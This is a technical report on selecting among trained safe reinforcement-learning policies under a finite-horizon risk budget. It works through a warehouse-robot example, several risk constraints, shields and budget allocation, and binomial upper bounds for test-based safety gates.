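# Choosing among safe reinforcement-learning policies under a finite-horizon risk budget

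## The decision: several trained policies and one limit on risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records harm or approaching harm, and sets a limit on that cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among the promising uses.

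Training produces a policy, which is a fixed rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to an action or to a distribution over actions. Projects usually end with multiple policies, trained with different algorithms, settings and random starts, and several of them appear to respect the risk limit. Somebody then has to choose one using test results that are partly due to chance.

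### A robot in a warehouse

Take a robot that carries items across a warehouse floor where people walk and a forklift drives. The usual mathematical model for such a task is the finite-horizon Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- a set of states S. A state holds the positions and speeds of the robot, the forklift and the people, plus the item on board and its destination;
- a set of actions A, here commands to the wheels and the arm;
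- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ comes next if the robot takes action a in state s. People and forklift drivers are unpredictable, so the same action can end differently. "Markov" means that these chances depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier;
- a reward r, here ten points for each item delivered;
- a safety cost c, here 1 for every step in which the robot touches a person or the forklift, and 0 otherwise;
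- a distribution ρ₀ from which the starting state comes;
- a horizon H, the maximum number of steps in an episode. With H = 1,000 and one step per second, an episode lasts just under 17 minutes.

*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) describes a similar task, in which a mobile manipulator picks up and delivers items while avoiding a moving forklift whose behaviour it does not know in advance. The robot observes 37 continuous numbers and chooses among 6,250 actions. The policy is a neural network because no table could list the right action for every such state.

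The designer decides what counts as a cost, and the choices vary a good deal. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses two distances. The robot incurs a cost inside the larger one, and the episode ends as a collision at the smaller one, so the robot has something to learn from before it hits anything. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use simulated tasks of 1,000 steps. A navigating robot incurs a cost for each kind of violation at each step, while a running robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. A total of 25 therefore means quite different things for navigation and running. In the warehouse, the cost starts at contact and the episode continues, so one episode can accumulate several units.

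An episode τ has a total reward R(τ) and a total cost C(τ), each a plain sum over the steps. (Training algorithms often discount, that is, give later steps less weight; Tetteh and Fleming discount in training and use the plain sums for testing.) A policy π determines only the distribution of these totals, because chance enters through the starting state, the transitions and sometimes the policy itself. The policy's return J(π) is the average of R(τ) over the episodes it generates. For this robot, an episode is unsafe if it has at least one contact before the horizon, and the unsafe probability p(π) is the chance that the next episode is unsafe.

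The constrained problem in its simplest form is then:

maximise J(π) over policies π, subject to K(π) ≤ b

where K is some measure of risk and b is the risk budget, the largest value allowed. Wachi and colleagues put the common formulations of safe reinforcement learning into this shape and count seven ways of filling in the constraint, which do not all limit the same thing. For the warehouse robot K(π) is the unsafe probability p(π), and the budget, written δ, is 5%. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, study this version and call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if it stays inside a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. A robot policy within the budget is 0.95-safe in their terms.

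Because the horizon is fixed, the best rule depends on how much time is left. With five seconds left and the shelf twenty metres away, for example, the robot has no reason to cut in front of the forklift. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this dependence but omits time from its notation for brevity. A designer can include it explicitly by adding the number of remaining steps to the state.

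Training searches for a solution to the constrained problem among all the policies the network can express, and it often falls short. A common method, the Lagrangian, subtracts the cost overrun times a weight λ from the return, and raises λ while the overrun lasts. Tetteh and Fleming note that with neural networks, this method does not guarantee that even the average cost ends up within budget. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, with a budget of 25, three standard algorithms ended with average costs of 47 to 52. The problem therefore comes up again after training, this time over a short list of finished policies and with estimates of J and p from test episodes.

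### Where the candidates come from

The obvious way to get several policies is to train with different algorithms. The three that exceeded the cost limit on PointGoal1 reached returns of about 25. A fourth, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), kept its average cost at 19 and earned a return of 2.9. These results would have been hard to predict from the algorithms' descriptions, which is a good reason to train several.

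Training with different penalty weights produces more candidate policies. A designer can add a bonus to the reward for staying in the safe set and hope that the resulting policy is safe enough. Paternain and colleagues object that the size of the bonus has no straightforward relation to the probability of staying safe, and that a large bonus can yield a policy that is safe because it never does the task. The practical answer is to try many weights. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of learning from recorded data, varied the cap on λ. In the DroneCircle task, the average cost was about 13 times its limit with a cap of 2, a quarter of the limit with a cap of 5, and zero with a cap of 10. In tasks where the cost was already low, the high caps could reduce the reward.

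*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fixes in advance the rule for choosing among the weights, in this case eight values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000. It first discards the values beyond the point where average return falls to 75% of the return with no penalty. From the rest, it keeps those whose return is not clearly below the no-penalty return, allowing for two standard errors, and chooses the one with the fewest violations. No value qualified in one environment, CarGoal, so a fallback was needed, which was to choose the value whose return came closest.

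A single training run also contains many policies, since each update of the network produces a new one. A policy saved during the run is called a checkpoint. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) describes the three rules that common software libraries use to choose which checkpoint to return: the last one, the one that scored best on episodes already collected for training, or the one that scored best on separate validation episodes. Users often accept the default without checking it. The choice of rule can make a large difference because performance goes down as well as up during training. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, runs of one method on closing a dishwasher peaked at an average success rate of 97.0%, while their last five checkpoints averaged 27.2%.

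The last source is chance. A training seed is a number that fixes the randomness in one training run, so the same procedure gives a different policy with a different seed. The seed controls different things in different setups. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a low-cost robot arm from human demonstrations. The seed set the initial network weights for policies trained from scratch, but for pretrained policies it set only the sampling order and noise.

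In this report, a recipe is the algorithm, its settings and the training budget, but not the training seed. The settings include the rule for picking a checkpoint, since a different rule can select a different policy from the same run. A recipe and a seed together produce one policy.

### Seeds for training and seeds for testing

An evaluation seed fixes the randomness in one test episode, including where the robot starts and what the forklift does. Tetteh and Fleming train most of their policies with three training seeds and run each policy on 100 episodes, with evaluation seeds counting up from 1000. Adding evaluation seeds provides more evidence about a policy they have already trained, whereas adding a training seed produces a new policy.

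Policies should also be tested on episodes they have not trained on, and using different seed numbers does not ensure this. *BiGym 2.0* starts its evaluation seeds at 620000, far above the seeds 1 to 199 used for its demonstrations. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a study of simulated driving, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used evaluation seeds 10000 to 10049, but the simulator mapped all of them back into the pool of 10,000 training scenarios. They therefore describe the result as performance on familiar scenarios. Another of their simulators had no working way to set the seed.

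Testing every candidate on the same evaluation seeds reduces the effect of chance on the differences between them. Echevarrieta and colleagues use 500 fixed starting states, separate from those used for validation. Chance is harder to control on physical hardware. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, the robot arm got different scores with the same checkpoint, even when the experimenters repeated the same ten object placements.

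### Approving a policy, approving a recipe

Test results can inform two different decisions. A warehouse operator may want to install one policy, such as the one from the third training run, and leave it unchanged. The other policies from the same training recipe then matter little, provided that the approved one has had enough testing. Or the operator may want to approve the recipe and train again whenever the floor plan changes, or once for each of forty warehouses. In that case, the policies the operator will install do not exist yet, and the ones already tested are a sample of what the recipe produces.

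Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, make a corresponding distinction between variability across repeated episodes of one fixed policy and variability across training runs. Repeated testing measures only the first, and measuring the second requires training several policies independently. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which studies agents that work in a computer terminal, repeats its full evaluation three times with five attempts per task, and states that the resulting spread comes from one fixed checkpoint.

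Policies trained with the same configuration can differ in risk by enough to matter. In the driving study, Tetteh and Fleming independently trained two sets of policies with the same effective configuration. The share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the cost budget differed between the sets by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 percentage points on the easy, medium and hard settings. Each of these gaps is larger than a 5% risk budget. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 training seeds in each of 8 environments and found that 3 seeds were too few to determine how the methods ranked.

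The same evidence can also lead to different decisions about a method and about a single policy. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* counts a method as safe on a task only if the policy from every training seed passes. A policy passes if the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 test episodes have an average cost of no more than 25. On Walker2d, a walking task, four of one method's five policies passed, but the fifth averaged 28.3, so the method failed. A user who needed only one walking policy still had four that passed.

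Recipe approval has a counterpart in American medical-device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans for changing AI-enabled devices after they reach the market. With such a plan, a manufacturer can update its software without a new marketing application for each covered change, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The plan has to cover how the manufacturer retrains the model and evaluates the result, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*, which describes the guidance as of around January 2025.

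The evaluation requirement also matters for the warehouse. If the operator tests every retrained policy before use, a training recipe that sometimes produces a bad policy mostly wastes training runs, although the test may miss some bad policies. Without testing, the operator would deploy every bad policy the recipe produces.

### Ten invented policies

A small example makes the later questions concrete. The example is invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

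The warehouse operator has trained two recipes, A and B, with five training seeds each, giving ten policies, A1 to A5 and B1 to B5. Each policy then runs for its own 200 test episodes, with evaluation seeds not used in training. The unsafe event is contact with a person or the forklift at any time before the horizon, and the budget δ is 5%. Each policy's return is its average over its 200 episodes, so a return of 96 corresponds to an average of 9.6 deliveries per episode.

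| Policy | Unsafe episodes (of 200) | Observed unsafe probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 3.0% | 96 |
| A2 | 7 | 3.5% | 98 |
| A3 | 8 | 4.0% | 100 |
| A4 | 9 | 4.5% | 102 |
| A5 | 10 | 5.0% | 104 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.5% | 88 |
| B2 | 1 | 0.5% | 90 |
| B3 | 2 | 1.0% | 92 |
| B4 | 2 | 1.0% | 94 |
| B5 | 34 | 17.0% | 116 |

Each recipe has 40 unsafe episodes in 1,000, but the two recipes spread them differently over their policies. The percentages are observed unsafe probabilities, the fractions of test episodes that were unsafe. The budget applies to the true probabilities, which the operator does not know.

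## What a finite-horizon risk budget limits

The warehouse operator's 5% budget limits the chance that an episode includes any contact. Many papers on safe reinforcement learning limit a different quantity, most often the average cost of an episode, and a policy can meet one limit while far exceeding another. Comparing two policies that both count as safe therefore requires knowing which quantity each study limited and over how many steps.

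### Five limits that papers call safety

Write C for the total cost of an episode, and E and P for the average and the probability over the episodes that a policy generates. The common limits are:

- expected episode cost: E[C] ≤ b;
- unsafe probability: P(the state is unsafe at one or more steps up to H) ≤ δ. The technical name is a joint chance constraint, because it covers all the steps jointly;
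- probability of a costly episode: P(C > d) ≤ δ, for some threshold d;
- conditional value at risk: CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where CVaR_α(C) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes, for example the worst 10%;
- no violation: P(C = 0) = 1.

Wachi and colleagues count expected cost among the most popular of these, largely because it is convenient. The expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs at each step, so the Lagrangian method can subtract a weighted cost from the reward at every step. Unsafe probability can't be split up this way, because a contact at step 700 makes an episode unsafe only if the robot has not already touched somebody. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an algorithm can still train on unsafe probability directly. Its estimates of how to change the policy are then correct on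 average but very noisy in long episodes, sometimes so noisy that training fails.

Allowing no violations is the strictest limit, and Wachi and colleagues note that it usually lowers the reward. In the warehouse there may be no policy that satisfies it, since a person can walk into a stopped robot.

### Which limits imply which

Start with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step, so that C is the number of unsafe steps. An unsafe episode has a count of at least 1 and a safe one has a count of 0. Averaging over episodes gives

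P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

Wachi and colleagues derive this from Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Keeping the expected count at or below 0.05 therefore guarantees that the probability of at least one unsafe event is at most 5%.

A limit on the expected count can reject policies whose unsafe probability is within the budget. The expected count equals the unsafe probability times the average number of unsafe steps in an unsafe episode. If the robot has a contact in 2% of episodes and each such episode has four seconds of contact, the expected count is 0.08. The policy fails a limit of 0.05 even though its unsafe probability is less than half the budget. If the designer instead assigns a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step and 0 to later steps, the episode cost is either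 0 or 1, and its average equals the unsafe probability. The state then needs a flag that records whether a contact has already happened. With this change, methods built for expected cost can limit unsafe probability, provided they use undiscounted sums.

Chen and Paternain define a family of limits that range from one on the expected number of unsafe steps to one on the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step. They slide a window of fixed length along the episode and count the windows that contain an unsafe step. A one-step window gives the number of unsafe steps, while a window as long as the episode gives a count of one if the episode is unsafe and zero otherwise. They prove that for every window length, an expected count of at most δ guarantees that the probability of an unsafe episode is at most δ. Intermediate windows can be stricter than either extreme because they can count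 the same unsafe step several times. With 11-step windows, for example, a one-step contact in the middle of an episode counts 11 times. In training, intermediate windows give a less noisy signal than the whole-episode window and one closer to the real goal than the step count. The paper's algorithm avoids the overcounting by adjusting the weight on safety according to whether whole episodes were safe.

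For limits with a threshold d, and costs that are never negative, two implications hold:

E[C] ≤ αd ⇒ CVaR_α(C) ≤ d ⇒ P(C > d) ≤ α.

The first holds because the worst fraction α of episodes contributes α × CVaR_α(C) to the mean, and the remaining episodes cannot contribute less than zero. The second holds because, if more than a fraction α of episodes had a cost above d, the worst fraction α would consist entirely of such episodes, and its average, CVaR_α(C), would be above d.

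Neither implication holds in reverse. If 5% of episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the cost exceeds 25 in only 5% of episodes, but the worst 10% of episodes average 500. A limit on the probability of exceeding d does not depend on how far above d the cost goes, whereas CVaR does.

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the second implication for a robot moving through a crowd. It applies the implication to a safety condition at a single moment. Low values are bad, so it requires the average over the lowest fraction of values to be at least zero. This CVaR limit does not directly bound the total cost of an episode.

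### Ninety harmless episodes and ten costly ones

Suppose one policy has 90 episodes at cost 0 and 10 at cost 100, while another has 100 episodes at cost 20 each. We ignore estimation error and treat these fractions as the true probabilities.

| Limit | 90 at 0 and 10 at 100 | All at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 25 | 10: passes | 20: passes |
| CVaR of the worst 10% at most 25 | 100: fails | 20: passes |
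| Cost above 25 in at most 5% of episodes | 10%: fails | 0%: passes |
| Any cost in at most 5% of episodes | 10%: fails | 100%: fails |
| No cost in any episode | fails | fails |

The first policy has the lower mean cost, but the worst tenth of its episodes have a cost of four times the budget. Which policy is preferable depends on what the cost measures. If it counts seconds slightly above a speed limit, 20 in every episode may be tolerable and 100 may not. If it counts seconds of contact with people, the second policy is clearly worse because it touches somebody in every episode. Both policies satisfy a limit on expected cost. Chen and Paternain object to such a limit in safety-critical work because it allows violations in every episode, as long as there are few enough of them.

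Whether a policy meets a CVaR limit depends on the fraction of worst episodes averaged, α, as well as on the budget. The worst 20% of the first policy's episodes average 50 and the worst 40% average 25, so the policy would fail a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 20% but pass it at α = 40%.

### A budget needs a horizon

Suppose that at each step, a policy that has had no contact so far has a constant chance q of one. It gets through H steps without contact with probability (1 − q)^H, so its unsafe probability is

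p = 1 − (1 − q)^H.

If the chance q of a safety violation is 1 in 10,000 at each step, independent of earlier steps, the chance of at least one violation is 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 18.1% over 2,000. The same policy would therefore meet a 10% risk budget in a 1,000-step study but exceed it in a 2,000-step study.

The warehouse robot's episodes last 1,000 one-second steps, so a 5% budget per episode allows a per-step contact probability q of about 1 in 19,500. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 steps, and a policy exactly at the budget would have at least one contact in 77% of shifts. To limit the risk to 5% per shift, the operator would need a budget of about 0.18% per episode, which is lower than the observed unsafe probability of any of the ten policies.

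A constant q is a simplification because the danger may be greatest at the loading dock or during shift changes. Doubling the horizon can then add more or less risk than the formula gives, depending on what happens in the extra time. The safest practice is to set the horizon to the length of time that matters in use and test over all of it.

Limits on total cost also depend on the horizon. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a mean cost limit of 25 allows violations in an average of 2.5% of steps in a 1,000-step episode and 5% in a 500-step episode. These limits also depend on how often the controller acts. A four-second contact adds 4 to the total cost at one step per second and 40 at ten steps per second, while the probability of a contact stays the same.

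### Discounting in training and plain sums in testing

Discounting multiplies a cost incurred t steps after the start by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a contact 500 steps into the episode has a weight of 0.0066. Even if the robot were certain to hit somebody at that step, the discounted expected count would still be far below 0.05. This is why Wachi and colleagues need γ = 1 for their proof that the expected count bounds the unsafe probability.

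Rescaling the budget only partly helps. Over 1,000 steps the discount weights add up to about 100, so a designer who wants a plain total of 25 might train with a discounted budget of 2.5, which works if costs arrive evenly. But a policy that incurs a cost of 1 on each of its first three steps, and none after that, has a discounted cost of 2.97 and a plain cost of 3. Another policy that is safe for 500 steps and then incurs a cost of 1 on every remaining step has a discounted cost of 0.65 and a plain cost of 500. The training budget therefore rules out the first policy, which meets the plain limit of 25, and allows the second, which exceeds it.

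*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the problem when training a policy for safety by using eventual discounting, which gives every episode with a violation the same penalty, however late the violation occurs. Minimising this penalty is equivalent to minimising the probability of a violation.

### Spreading the budget over the steps

A policy acts one step at a time, so a system that enforces an episode budget during operation needs a rule for single steps. The simplest is a union-bound allocation, which gives each step t an allowance δ_t, with the allowances summing to at most δ. If the chance of a violation at each step is within its allowance, then by Boole's inequality the chance of any violation during the episode is at most δ, even if the steps are not independent. Splitting a 5% budget evenly over 1,000 steps allows a 0.005% chance of violation per step.

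Goodall and Belardinelli use such allowances in a shield, a mechanism that checks each proposed action and can replace it. The agent has a task policy, which pursues reward, and a backup policy, which minimises the chance of a violation. At step t the shield estimates the chance of any future violation if the agent took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy. If this is below δ_t, the action goes ahead, and if not, the backup policy acts. Their theorem puts the total chance of a violation at δ or less under these conditions:

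- the allowances add up to no more than δ;
- from every starting state, the backup policy's own chance of a violation is below δ;
- the shield judges correctly whether each action is within its allowance.

The condition on the backup policy looks too weak. Suppose an episode has two steps, δ is 5%, and each step has an allowance of 2.5%. The first step carries an unavoidable risk of 4%. The second is harmless unless the task policy chooses an action with a risk of 2.4%. The backup policy's total risk is 4%, which meets the condition. But the shield uses the backup policy for the first step and then allows the 2.4% action, so the total risk is 6.3%. A sufficient condition would be that the backup policy's starting risk plus all the allowances is at most δ.

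In most cases, however, the even split is too conservative, as Goodall and Belardinelli note. At every step, the warehouse robot would have to fit all its future risk into 0.005% before the task policy could act. They prefer to carry unused budget forward. Subtracting an action's entire future risk would count the same later danger repeatedly, so they subtract only the immediate risk and condition the remainder on survival. If b is the budget left and r the immediate risk, the new budget is (b − r)/(1 − r). Starting from 5%, a step with a 1% risk leaves 4.04%.

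#### An equal split over intervals

Wang and colleagues divide the episode into K control intervals. Let β be the largest risk in any interval, given that the robot has been safe until then. The chance of staying safe throughout is at least (1 − β)^K, so an episode budget δ permits

β = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K).

Because each β is conditional on safety so far, this calculation does not require independence either. For a 5% budget and 1,000 intervals, β is 0.00513%, slightly more than the 0.005% from dividing the budget equally. The difference is larger when the budget is large and the intervals are few. With δ = 50% and K = 10, β is 6.7% instead of 5%.

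Keeping the risk in each interval below β is harder. In DiffCVaR, an optimisation layer takes the control that the learned policy proposes and finds the nearest one that satisfies the safety constraints. The guarantee assumes that the robot starts safe, that the layer always finds such a control, that its model of how the obstacles may move is right, and that a risk bound computed at the start of an interval holds until the next one.

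The experiments relax some of this. The layer considers only the three nearest obstacles, and it can loosen the constraints when no control satisfies them. The simulator supplies the parameters of the obstacles' random motion. The risk budget is 0.5 per step, with ten steps per second, so (1 − β)^K falls to 0.1% after one second. A tighter bound in the paper puts the risk per step at about 0.2, which still guarantees only about a 10% chance of staying safe for one second. In the tests, the robot collided in 2.6% of episodes among 20 obstacles, a far lower rate than any of the 11 methods listed beside it. This result is good evidence for the method, but it does not depend on the guarantee at this setting.

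#### A threshold recomputed at every step

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, works with cost instead of probability. Let B be the cost budget, C_t the cost so far, and T − t the number of steps left. The threshold for the next action is

τ_t = (B − C_t)/(T − t),

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero and a factor that tightens the threshold in dense or changing traffic. The shield allows an action if its immediate cost is at most τ_t and uses a fallback action otherwise. Tomashevskiy assumes that a fallback within the threshold always exists and that the shield estimates costs accurately.

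The paper's bound on total cost also relies on an unnecessary assumption, that the thresholds add up to no more than about B. Total cost can never exceed B, because each step can use at most a fraction 1/(T − t) of the remaining budget. The assumption is also often false. With B = 25 and T = 1,000, the thresholds for an agent that incurs no cost add up to about 187, because the rule spreads the unspent budget over fewer and fewer steps.

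The rule suits graded costs better than costs of 0 or 1. With the same numbers and a cost of 1 per contact, the threshold starts at 0.025 and stays below 1 for 975 steps, so the shield blocks every contact. For the last 25 steps the threshold is 1, and the shield would allow a contact at each one. Tomashevskiy uses a cost based on closeness to other vehicles, so the shield loosens more gradually.

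In four simulated driving tasks, adding the shield to a policy reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. This comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from recomputing the threshold and how much would have come from any shield. The budget limits closeness, so it does not by itself quantify the probability of a collision.

#### Why chance upsets a running budget

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) shows that tracking a budget by subtracting the cost incurred so far works when each action's outcome is certain. This method can fail when outcomes are uncertain and the system admits actions according to their expected future cost.

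Suppose the robot has a cost budget of 10 left and enters a corridor. The corridor is equally likely to be clear, which adds no cost, or blocked, which adds an unavoidable cost of 20. The expected cost is 10, so entering is within budget, even though the robot overspends if the corridor is blocked. If the corridor is clear, the robot still has 10 left and may spend it later. If it does, the average cost across the two cases is 15, which exceeds the budget.

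Brahmanage and Kumar fix this by making the new budget depend on the state the agent reaches. The budget equals the lowest expected cost achievable from that state, plus any slack the agent had before the action. In the example, the robot gets a budget of 20 in the blocked corridor and 0 in the clear one, which average to 10. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that policies following this rule respect the limit on expected discounted cost. Individual episodes can still have a cost of 20, so the result does not limit the probability of a high-cost episode.

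A running budget of probability has the same problem. If the two corridors carry unavoidable risks of 20% and 0%, and the robot may later use a remaining budget of 10% in the clear one, the total risk is 15% against a budget of 10%. Goodall and Belardinelli's carried-forward budget can have this problem because it does not distinguish between the states the agent may land in. They compare their shield with ProbShield, which divides the risk among possible next states but has a more complicated set of actions. Their shield earned more reward than ProbShield in all four test environments. In one of them, its safety probability was 0.951 ± 0.009 and ProbShield's was 0.990, against a requirement of 0.96.

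### How hard it is to learn under a probability limit

Researchers have generally considered it harder to learn a policy under a limit on the probability of a high-cost episode than under a limit on expected cost. If the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can efficiently find the best policy under an expected-cost limit. A probability limit depends on the distribution of total episode cost, and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally non-convex.

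In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) study the limit P(C > d) ≤ δ for discounted cost in tasks without a fixed end. They prove that although the computation may be hard, the amount of data required need not grow much.

Lu and Yi's main step is to add the remaining cost budget to the state. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that a policy eventually exceeds the budget if it is in state s at step h with b left. At the end of the calculation, q is 1 if b is negative. At each earlier step, q is the average of its values over the possible next states, after subtracting the cost of the action from b. To keep the table of q values finite, Lu and Yi round costs up and the starting budget down, and stop the calculation once the discounted cost can no longer matter much. Both choices err on the side of safety.

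The learner does not know the transition probabilities, so it samples next states for every state and action and puts a confidence region around each estimate. It then computes q with the worst probabilities in those regions. Using the same samples for every policy, time and budget level reduces the number of samples needed. If the true probabilities lie within the regions, the safety bound holds for all the policies at once, including one the learner picks after looking at the data.

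Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

|S||A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The policy that the learner returns has to satisfy the original limit δ. Its return may fall short by ε of the best policy that satisfies a stricter limit, δ − ρ, under the rounded calculation. Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do substantially better across all such problems.

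The first term is the number of samples usually needed to learn a good policy with no safety limit, and the second is the number added by certifying safety close to the limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, the first term is 4 million samples per state and action. A safety margin ρ of 1% adds 1 million, whereas a margin of 0.1% adds 100 million. Enforcing the probability limit therefore takes far more samples when the best policies lie right at the limit than when good policies exist well inside it.

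These results hold for deterministic policies in problems with finitely many states and actions, where each action can lead to only a few next states and the learner can sample from any state at will. The warehouse robot is well outside this setting. The results also assume a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy under the certified constraints, so they don't address how hard it is to compute one.

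Lu and Yi test the method on a simulated power network with a battery, where the chance of too much line overload must not exceed 15%. They compare it with a common substitute, the expected-cost limit E[C] ≤ δd, which guarantees the probability limit but excludes some policies that satisfy it. With 5,000 samples per state and action, their method found the best policy in all 60 trials. The substitute reduced the return by about 0.2% even with perfect knowledge of the network, a small loss that has no benefit if the 15% limit is what the operator wants.

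A second algorithm, for policies that choose actions at random, learns from whole episodes and needs no table of transition probabilities. It is not guaranteed to find the best policy, or even one that stays within the risk budget. The algorithm therefore runs its final candidate policy on fresh episodes and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on the violation probability is within the budget.

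## Estimating unsafe probability from test episodes

Lu and Yi's final check is an upper confidence bound on the probability of an unsafe episode, computed from fresh episodes. It works for policies trained by any method, and users do not need to understand the network, because the bound requires only a count of unsafe episodes and a few assumptions about the test.

### From a count to an upper bound

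Take one policy, chosen before the test starts, with an unknown unsafe probability p. Run it for n episodes and let X be the number of unsafe ones. If the episodes are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, then X has a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

Write F(k; n, p) for the probability of k or fewer unsafe episodes, the sum of these terms from 0 to k. The observed unsafe probability k/n is right on average, but in any one test it can easily come out lower than p. An upper bound has to allow for a lucky test. The higher p is, the less likely a low count becomes, so the bound is the highest value at which a count as low as the observed one still has a probability of at least 5%:

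p_U = max{ q : F(k; n, q) ≥ 0.05 }.

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence. It falls below the true p only if F(k; n, p) is less than 0.05, and counts that low have a combined probability under 5%, whatever p is. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) give this proof for robot policies in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. They add that no method can improve on the bound without adding its own randomness, and that most of the usual intervals for a proportion do not guarantee their stated confidence. For example, the textbook interval based on the normal distribution has zero width after any test with no unsafe episodes, however short.

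The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The episodes are independent. A gripper that wears out during the test breaks this assumption, and so do repeated evaluation seeds. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic once the seed is set, 200 runs over 50 seeds contain only 50 results.
- The policy is fixed. It does not learn during the test, and nobody chose it because it did well on these same episodes (choosing the best of several needs a correction). A policy from another training seed needs its own test.
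- The test conditions match the conditions of use, including the starting states, the behaviour of people and forklifts, and the horizon.

### Tests with no unsafe episodes

If no episode is unsafe, F(0; n, q) is simply (1 − q)^n. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and it is within a budget δ when

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − δ).

For small budgets this is close to 3/δ. The last column of the table gives the running time for the warehouse robot, whose episodes last 1,000 seconds.

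| Unsafe probability at most | Episodes needed, none unsafe | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 16 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 83 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 832 hours |

A simulator can easily run 2,995 episodes. A single physical robot would need almost five weeks of continuous operation to run them, and one contact would invalidate the result.

Shortening the episodes barely reduces the total testing time. A budget of 5% per eight-hour shift came to about 0.18% per episode, and showing that a policy meets that limit takes 1,683 episodes without a contact. That is about 468 hours of driving, compared with 472 hours for 59 shifts without a contact.

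A test that allows no unsafe episodes can also reject good policies. A policy with a true unsafe probability of 1%, a fifth of the budget, gets through 59 episodes without a contact only 55% of the time. The operator can instead plan a longer test that allows some unsafe episodes. For a 5% budget, the test can allow one unsafe episode if it has at least 93 episodes, two if at least 124, three if at least 153 and four if at least 181.

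### What a gate lets through

In the invented example, B3 had 2 unsafe episodes in 200, which gives an upper bound of 3.1% on its unsafe probability. A5 had 10, so its observed rate of 5% meets the 5% limit, but its upper bound is 8.3%. A1's observed rate is 3%, and its upper bound of 5.8% also exceeds the limit. A policy tested on 200 episodes can have at most 4 unsafe ones for its upper bound to meet the limit. When each policy is judged on its own, B1 to B4 pass and the other six fail.

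The simplest safety gate passes any policy whose observed unsafe probability is at most 5%, which here means 10 or fewer unsafe episodes. The table compares it with a gate that requires the upper bound to be at most 5%.

| True unsafe probability | Chance of 10 or fewer unsafe (simple gate passes) | Chance of 4 or fewer unsafe (bound within 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 95% |
| 3% | 96% | 28% |
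| 4% | 82% | 10% |
| 5% | 58% | 3% |
| 6% | 34% | under 1% |
| 8% | 7% | under 1% |

The simple gate passes a policy with a true unsafe rate of 6% about one time in three. The stricter gate almost never passes such a policy, but it rejects one with a true rate of 3% nearly three times in four. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other, while a longer test reduces both. With 1,000 episodes, the bound stays within 5% for up to 38 unsafe episodes, and a policy with a true rate of 3% passes about 94% of the time.

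Vincent and colleagues prove that a gate based on an upper bound with error rate η (here 5%) accepts an over-budget policy with probability at most η. They checked this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that failed if its torso left a permitted range of heights. They took 20 sequences of random actions, tested each on 10 episodes, and repeated every test 1,000 times. The measured acceptance rates closely followed the binomial prediction.

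The guarantee limits how often over-budget policies pass the test. The fraction of passing policies that are over budget also depends on how many of the tested policies were over budget, so the guarantee alone doesn't determine it. For example, if every policy a project tests is over budget, then every policy that passes is too.

Vincent and colleagues recommend testing safety first, then running separate episodes to bound the performance of a policy that has passed. The warehouse operator has measured both safety and return on the same 200 episodes. If safe episodes also tend to have high returns, the return estimates for policies that passed by luck will be too high.

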